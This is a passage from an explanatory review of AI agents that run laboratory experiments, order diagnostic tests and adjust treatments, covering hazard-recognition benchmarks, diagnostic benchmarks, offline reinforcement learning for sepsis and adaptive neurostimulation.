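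The agent found the best well in about seven injections, against 14.5 for a random order, but random order is easy to beat on this plate. All four permanganate wells produced at least 27% as much dye signal as the best well, while no other oxidant exceeded about 8%. A simple program could measure one random well for each of the six oxidants, then the other three wells of the oxidant that gave the strongest signal. It would reach the best well at injection 6.9 on average, about as quickly as the agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is not a fair comparison with informed strategies. The agent's interpretation of the spectra was more impressive, since the simple program would need someone else to do that.

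The budget also affected how the agent explored. In the one campaign that allowed 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st injection. An exploration budget can change the search strategy as well as limit cost, so researchers should specify whether they want a quick answer or a complete set of measurements.

The gates do not check whether an experiment is chemically dangerous. In this campaign, the agent had proposed the oxidants, but experimental chemists reviewed the design and people prepared the plate. After the reactions had run for 16 hours, a chemist added a substance to stop them before the agent took any measurements. The worst the agent could easily do was waste instrument time and small amounts of sample, since each injection used only 0.2 microlitres. An agent that chose which chemicals to mix next would need a separate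 hazard check, which Liu and colleagues propose to add.

### How often models miss hazards

A hazard check could use a language model. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models recognise danger. They photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink with a robot's cameras, and created 164 tasks ranging from harmless to ones a robot should refuse. They gave 33 models multiple-choice questions, and also asked them to identify hazards, assess risks and plan what to do. People with relevant training took the same tests.

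The table shows some of the results. The safety score combines performance on the more open-ended questions, and the last column gives the percentage of moderate- and high-risk tasks whose danger was underrated.

| Participant | Multiple-choice accuracy | Safety score | Danger underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
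| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32b | 74.1% | 36.6 | 50.0% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not predict the other results well. The five models in the table had similar accuracy on those questions, but RoboBrain, a model built for robots, underrated danger about twice as often as Gemini-3-Pro. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 70 of the more dangerous tasks, so the ten-point gap between Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, but the gap between the models and people is too large to be explained that way.

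Sun and colleagues trace many errors to perception. The models they examined gave more attention to opaque, high-contrast objects than to transparent glassware. Higher-resolution images helped, and removing explicit safety rules from the prompt made the models perform much worse on safety. Some of the weakness may therefore come from poor cameras or instructions, which a laboratory can improve without a new model.

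Newer models have replaced the leading ones in this test, so these figures should not be used as current error rates. The models only answered questions, and no robot acted on their plans. A model could also score perfectly in the last column by calling every task dangerous, so a laboratory judging a safety gate would also need to know how many safe experiments it would block.

Besides recognising hazards, a robot has to notice what its last action did. The benchmark *Labference* (2026) tests this with tasks such as weighing. If the target is 200 grams and the scale shows 150, the robot should add 50 grams. It must rely on the reading and not on what it tried to do, because a weight that misses the pan doesn't change the load.

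In early tests, models trained to turn images and instructions directly into robot movements sometimes chose the wrong weight but picked it up and moved it successfully. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. It was also slow to decide. With so few trials, its true completion rate could be between about 45% and 97%. *Labference* records the choice and the movement separately because they need different remedies. For example, if a robot chooses the wrong bottle, a better gripper would not correct the choice and could make the robot more likely to add the wrong chemical.

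### When several checks share a mistake

Adding checks reduces risk only if they do not all miss the same dangerous proposals. If one check misses 23% of dangerous proposals, two independent checks with the same miss rate would let about 5% through, and three about 1%. But two language models may both overlook the same glass flask. If someone mislabels a bottle, the experiment may pass the simulation, the list of forbidden mixtures and a language-model review because all three checks are applied to the wrong chemical.

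Some protections work even when every check has failed. *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the total energy an experiment can release, using inert gas to prevent unwanted oxidation, and fitting pressure vessels with relief valves that work without software. Using small quantities also helps, although a result from a tiny sample may not show how a larger batch will behave. Like a low starting dose in a drug trial, these measures limit the harm from a mistake but still let the agent explore.

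None of the experiments and simulations above measured whether such protections prevent irreversible harm. Anubis and Dual-GP searched artificial problems and existing data, Liu and colleagues' agent measured reactions that had already finished, and the LABSHIELD models assessed photographs. These are sensible starting points, but they mostly show how agents perform when mistakes do little harm.

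A laboratory could get better evidence without putting anyone in danger. Xu and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults to measure how often a system misjudges whether a trial is valid, and the same approach could test safety gates. Engineers could disconnect the equipment, submit hundreds of commands that experts know to be dangerous, mixed with safe ones, and count the dangerous commands that pass and the safe ones that the gate blocks. They should also include false sensor readings and mislabelled bottles, since a gate that works with correct information may fail when that information is wrong. The test would cover only dangers that someone had thought to include, so the laboratory would still need relief valves and small batches.

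## AI that orders tests and adjusts treatment

Diagnosis is also a series of experiments. After each question, examination or test, the doctor updates their belief about what is wrong and decides whether to test further or start treatment. Questions do almost no harm, but some tests injure patients, and a disease can get worse while the doctor waits for results.

### When an invasive test is worth its risk

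Suppose a patient may have a disease that kills 30% of untreated patients and 10% of treated ones. The treatment also kills 5% of people who get it without having the disease. A biopsy would show for certain whether the patient has the disease, but it kills 1% of patients. The table gives the patient's overall risk of death under each choice.

| Chance of disease | No treatment | Treatment without a biopsy | Biopsy first |
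|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 9.9% |

If the chance of disease is 2%, the biopsy doubles the risk of death compared with doing nothing. If it is 30%, the biopsy is clearly the best choice. If it is 90%, the doctor should treat immediately, because the biopsy result would rarely change the treatment. With these figures, the biopsy is worth its risk when the chance of disease is between about 5% and 82%.

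A safer test can move a patient into or out of this range. Suppose a harmless blood test is positive in 95% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. A positive result raises a 2% chance of disease to 9%, which makes the biopsy worthwhile. A negative result lowers a 30% chance to 3%, so the doctor can skip the biopsy. If all patients with a 30% chance have the blood test first, more than half avoid the biopsy, and the average risk of death for the whole group falls from 4.0% to 3.7%.

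### Cases that release findings on request

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tests how well language models make such choices. Its benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participant, a doctor or an AI system, starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the participant asks for it.

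Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit. Software converts each test order into a billing code and looks up the price at a large US health system. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

Nori and colleagues also built MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3 playing the panel. The AI systems tried all 304 cases, while 21 doctors worked on the 56 most recent.

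| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel barely improved o3's accuracy, but when given a budget it cut the cost by about 70%. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO started with a question about hand sanitiser, which was cheaper and safer than testing, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test then supported the correct diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

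The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they could not use search engines or reference works. A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right, while doctors got 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, so most of the gap remained even with references.

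### Results on emergency patients

The journal cases are unusual and include no patients who are healthy or have only minor complaints. An agent tuned on such cases may learn to expect serious disease in everyone. If it treated the 2% chance of disease in the biopsy example as 30%, it would order a biopsy that doubled the patient's risk of death. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

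Records from emergency departments provide more ordinary patients. The *Science* version of SDBench added a set of these records, and EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and doctors 47%. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MIRA in a copy of a hospital record system. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs and scheduled operations, but its actions affected no real patients. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 past cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and 71.1% for a group of mostly residents. It also asked for a physical examination more often than the doctors did.

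Every patient in MIRA's test had one of eight diseases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 9,302 visits for chest pain, regardless of diagnosis, and it took 94 different diagnoses to cover half of them. On a sample of 400 visits, the best of ten open-weight models was right about half the time. Even so, some newer models did better than doctors who attempted the same cases.

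Wu and colleagues also found that the models missed between 24% and 45% of conditions that need immediate treatment, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs. The most accurate model, Qwen3.8-27B, was also the cheapest, with a median of $105 of tests per patient, but it missed 30.2% of these emergencies. A related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, missed 24.5% and typically ordered $374 of tests. The sample included 139 patients with such conditions, so the difference is about eight people and could be due to chance. But a hospital that compared only accuracy and cost would not know to check whether the cheaper model missed more emergencies.

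These were fairly small models that anyone can download, so the figures do not describe the strongest systems available in late 2026. Counting dangerous misses separately would be useful for those systems too.

### Results that nobody recorded

An agent may order a test that the patient's doctors never ran, and the benchmark must still return something. Nori and colleagues first returned "Not Available", but this hinted to participants that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper generate a made-up result consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses found eight questionable and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

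But a reviewer can easily miss a bias spread over many plausible numbers, and the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents them. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) looked for effects of this kind. Its main test was inconclusive, partly because the smaller of its two agents made little use of laboratory results, ranking the right diagnosis first in 20.7% of cases with the real results and 19.6% with none. In 175 cases of diseases that laboratory tests usually identify, real results raised the larger agent's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and switching between two versions of the simulator changed it by the same amount. The researchers chose this subset after the main test, so the finding needs confirmation, but it suggests that a simulator can influence scores as much as the test results do.

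When an agent orders a test that nobody ran, Wu and colleagues' environment instead charges for it and reports that no result is available, which could give agents the same clue that Nori and colleagues wanted to remove. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) studies how an agent can limit the risk of stopping its tests too early. It also replays records, from 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and warns that such a replay cannot show what would have happened if the doctors had tested differently.

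### What a price in money leaves out

Nori and colleagues defend using a test's price as a rough measure of its invasiveness and delay as well as its expense. This works for many tests, since operations and biopsies cost more than blood tests. But an MRI scan usually costs more than a CT scan, although only the CT scan exposes the patient to radiation. An exercise test costs much less than threading a tube into the heart's arteries, but the exercise could kill a patient who is having a heart attack.

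A test's price also leaves out the harm from waiting for the result. In the biopsy example, suppose the result takes several days and the wait adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for patients who have the disease. The biopsy is then worthwhile only if the chance of disease is between about 7% and 41%, compared with 5% to 82% without the delay. A patient with a 60% chance of disease should now get treatment immediately, even though the price of the biopsy hasn't changed.

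Some tests also limit later options. An exploratory operation can leave scar tissue that makes the next operation more dangerous, so the order of tests matters even when the total bill is the same. Replayed cases cannot include this effect, because the patient's body does not respond to anything the agent does. Dual control treats the patient's condition and the agent's belief about it as parts of one state, and in a replay the agent's actions change only the belief.

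Some newer work tries to fill these gaps. *GraphDx* (2026) ranks each possible test by

$$\frac{V}{1+\mathrm{Cost}\times\mathrm{Inv}},$$

where $V$ is the test's value for the diagnosis and $\mathrm{Inv}$ apparently measures its invasiveness. Because the formula multiplies cost by invasiveness, a test that costs almost nothing gets almost no penalty, however invasive it is. Adding the two terms would avoid this, though a large enough $V$ could still outweigh any danger. A separate limit on bodily risk, like those in safe exploration, would avoid both problems.

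Delay is easier to simulate. *Asclepius* (2026) tests agents in a simulated emergency department with several patients at once. Test results arrive late, and patients get worse on schedules the agent cannot see. It scores agents on timeliness as well as diagnosis. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a language-model agent stabilised virtual patients in acute-care scenarios that medical students had attempted more than 14,000 times. Such simulators can penalise an agent for waiting, but the patient's decline is only as realistic as the rules programmers wrote for it.

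### An AI that questions real patients

The next step is to let an AI system gather information from patients who have not yet been diagnosed. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's AMIE at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked 100 adults about their symptoms by text chat before their urgent-care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It could not order tests or treatment.

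The study had several safeguards outside the model. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it for reasons fixed in advance, such as a risk of harm or a patient's distress. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 patients, that result is still consistent with a need to intervene in up to about 3% of conversations.

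AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, based on patients' records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the patient's conversation with AMIE. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients did better because of AMIE.

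This is a sensible first use of such a system on people because asking questions rarely harms anyone, but it provides little evidence about whether AMIE would order a biopsy at the right time. Microsoft has also announced a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

### Learning treatment from past records

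An agent that chooses treatments could learn without experimenting on anyone, by studying records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients. Computer scientists call this *offline reinforcement learning*. Doctors have already done the exploring by treating similar patients differently. Where all doctors choose the same treatment, however, the records contain nothing about the alternatives.

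The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Komorowski's team sorted the conditions of intensive-care patients into 750 states and the possible doses of the two treatments into 25 combinations. From the patients' records, the software estimated how each combination changed a patient's state over four hours, then worked backwards from survival or death to find the best combination for each state.

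On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses had the lowest death rate. There are serious objections to treating this as good evidence for the recommendations.

One objection is *hidden confounding*, in which something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. The invented figures below describe a drug that reduces deaths by a fifth and that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients.

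| Patients | With the drug | Died | Without the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Very ill | 800 | 256 (32%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 272 (27%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

In the records overall, the drug seems to increase deaths from 16% to 27%. Software can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was, but not if doctors judged severity from something they saw at the bedside and never wrote down. The same problem could explain the AI Clinician's result, because patients with a straightforward illness may be both more likely to survive and more likely to get the dose the software recommends.

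Another objection is that very few past patients received the treatment that the software would have chosen. A common way to estimate how well a new policy would have done is *weighted importance sampling*:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{b(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}.$$

$G_i$ is the outcome for patient $i$, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The weight $w_i$ compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the doctors' usual practice $b$ were to choose the doses the patient got at each step $t$. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's choices therefore count for more.

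If the software recommends a single dose at each step, any patient who got a different dose at any step has a weight of zero. Over three days there are 18 four-hour steps. Even if doctors agree with the software 80% of the time, only about 180 of 10,000 patients match at every step. If they agree half the time, the expected number is 0.04. The estimate can then depend on a handful of patients, and it becomes less reliable when the software favours treatments that doctors rarely use. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) cites data in which some treatment choices were up to 6,400 times as common as others, which made this kind of estimate unreliable even before considering confounding.

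Some other measures score software by how closely its choices match those of doctors. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that software can score well by copying habits unrelated to making patients better. For instance, doctors may stop a drug because a dying patient's family has asked them to end treatment, and software that copied this could learn to stop the drug whenever a patient is close to death.

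Later studies also claimed gains, one of 10 percentage points and another of 32%. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examined such methods using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients and describes a failure in which the reward itself is confounded. If the reward is a patient's recovery, and recovery depends mainly on how mild the stroke was, the software may credit a drug for recoveries that occurred because doctors gave it to patients with milder strokes. As a check, the study re-evaluated the policies after removing the part of each outcome explained by the patient's initial prognosis.

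Moving the AI Clinician to a new setting also caused problems. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), researchers who assessed it for emergency departments found that fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment. An agent that needs intensive care data would have had to base its early decisions largely on guesses.

Language models that recommend treatment from records face a similar difficulty. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), reviewers judged that an agent's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the care patients actually received on their first day. This is encouraging, but doctors sometimes depart from a guideline for good reasons they do not record, and following guidelines more closely does not necessarily save more patients.

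*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* concluded in August 2026 that reinforcement learning was still far from clinical use. *Medical world models* (2026) recommends limiting such policies by their uncertainty and by what doctors consider plausible, and testing them prospectively. A randomised trial would remove the link between severity of illness and treatment, but it would have to meet the usual requirements of consent and equipoise. Researchers can still use records to choose which policies are worth a trial and to reject obviously dangerous ones.

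### Algorithms that adjust treatment on people

Electrical stimulation of the nervous system is one of the few treatments where software has deliberately tried different settings on patients. It suits this kind of learning because many effects appear within minutes and fade when the current is turned off. In 2018, Yanan Sui and colleagues reported that a method related to SafeOpt, which Sui had introduced, safely improved spinal-cord stimulation in clinical experiments.

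In 2022 Parisa Sarikhani and colleagues tested software that adjusts the current in deep brain stimulation to reduce trembling, using two ways to keep the current within safe limits. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and Bayesian optimisation chose the next setting to try. In one version, a clinician first set the highest safe current. In the other, the software used a safe form of Bayesian optimisation to estimate how much the patient could tolerate.

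The team tested the system on 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. The best automatic settings reduced tremor about as well as the settings clinicians had chosen earlier. The software needed about 15 trials per patient when a clinician set the limit and about 18 when it found the limit itself. Having a clinician set the limit saves only about three trials per patient, so the main reason to do it is safety. Even if none of 15 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

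Stimulation can cause harm that continues after the current is switched off. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* notes that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that the safe limits vary between patients. In its simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation did badly when the treatment had only a small effect, as is common in neurology and psychiatry. The model's uncertainty was highest at the edges of the permitted range, so the software kept testing there. One of those edges is the strongest current allowed, so in a patient this inefficient learning would also increase the risk of harm.

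Many benefits are also harder to measure than tremor. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes methods in which patients compare each setting with the previous one, much as they would compare lenses at an optician's. This lets patients decide what matters to them, but their condition and needs change over time, so the best setting may change too.

Devices can also adapt without trying settings just to gather information. In February 2025 the FDA approved a Medtronic brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that raises or lowers the current in response to brain signals, within limits set by a clinician. The iLet, an automatic insulin pump for type 1 diabetes, starts with only the patient's weight and adjusts its dosing based on their blood sugar readings. It learns from doses it would give anyway, so patients face no extra risk from probing.

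In a trial published in 2022, researchers assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment for 13 weeks. A standard measure of average blood sugar fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. Severe episodes of low blood sugar, which can be fatal, occurred 17.7 times per 100 people per year with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.
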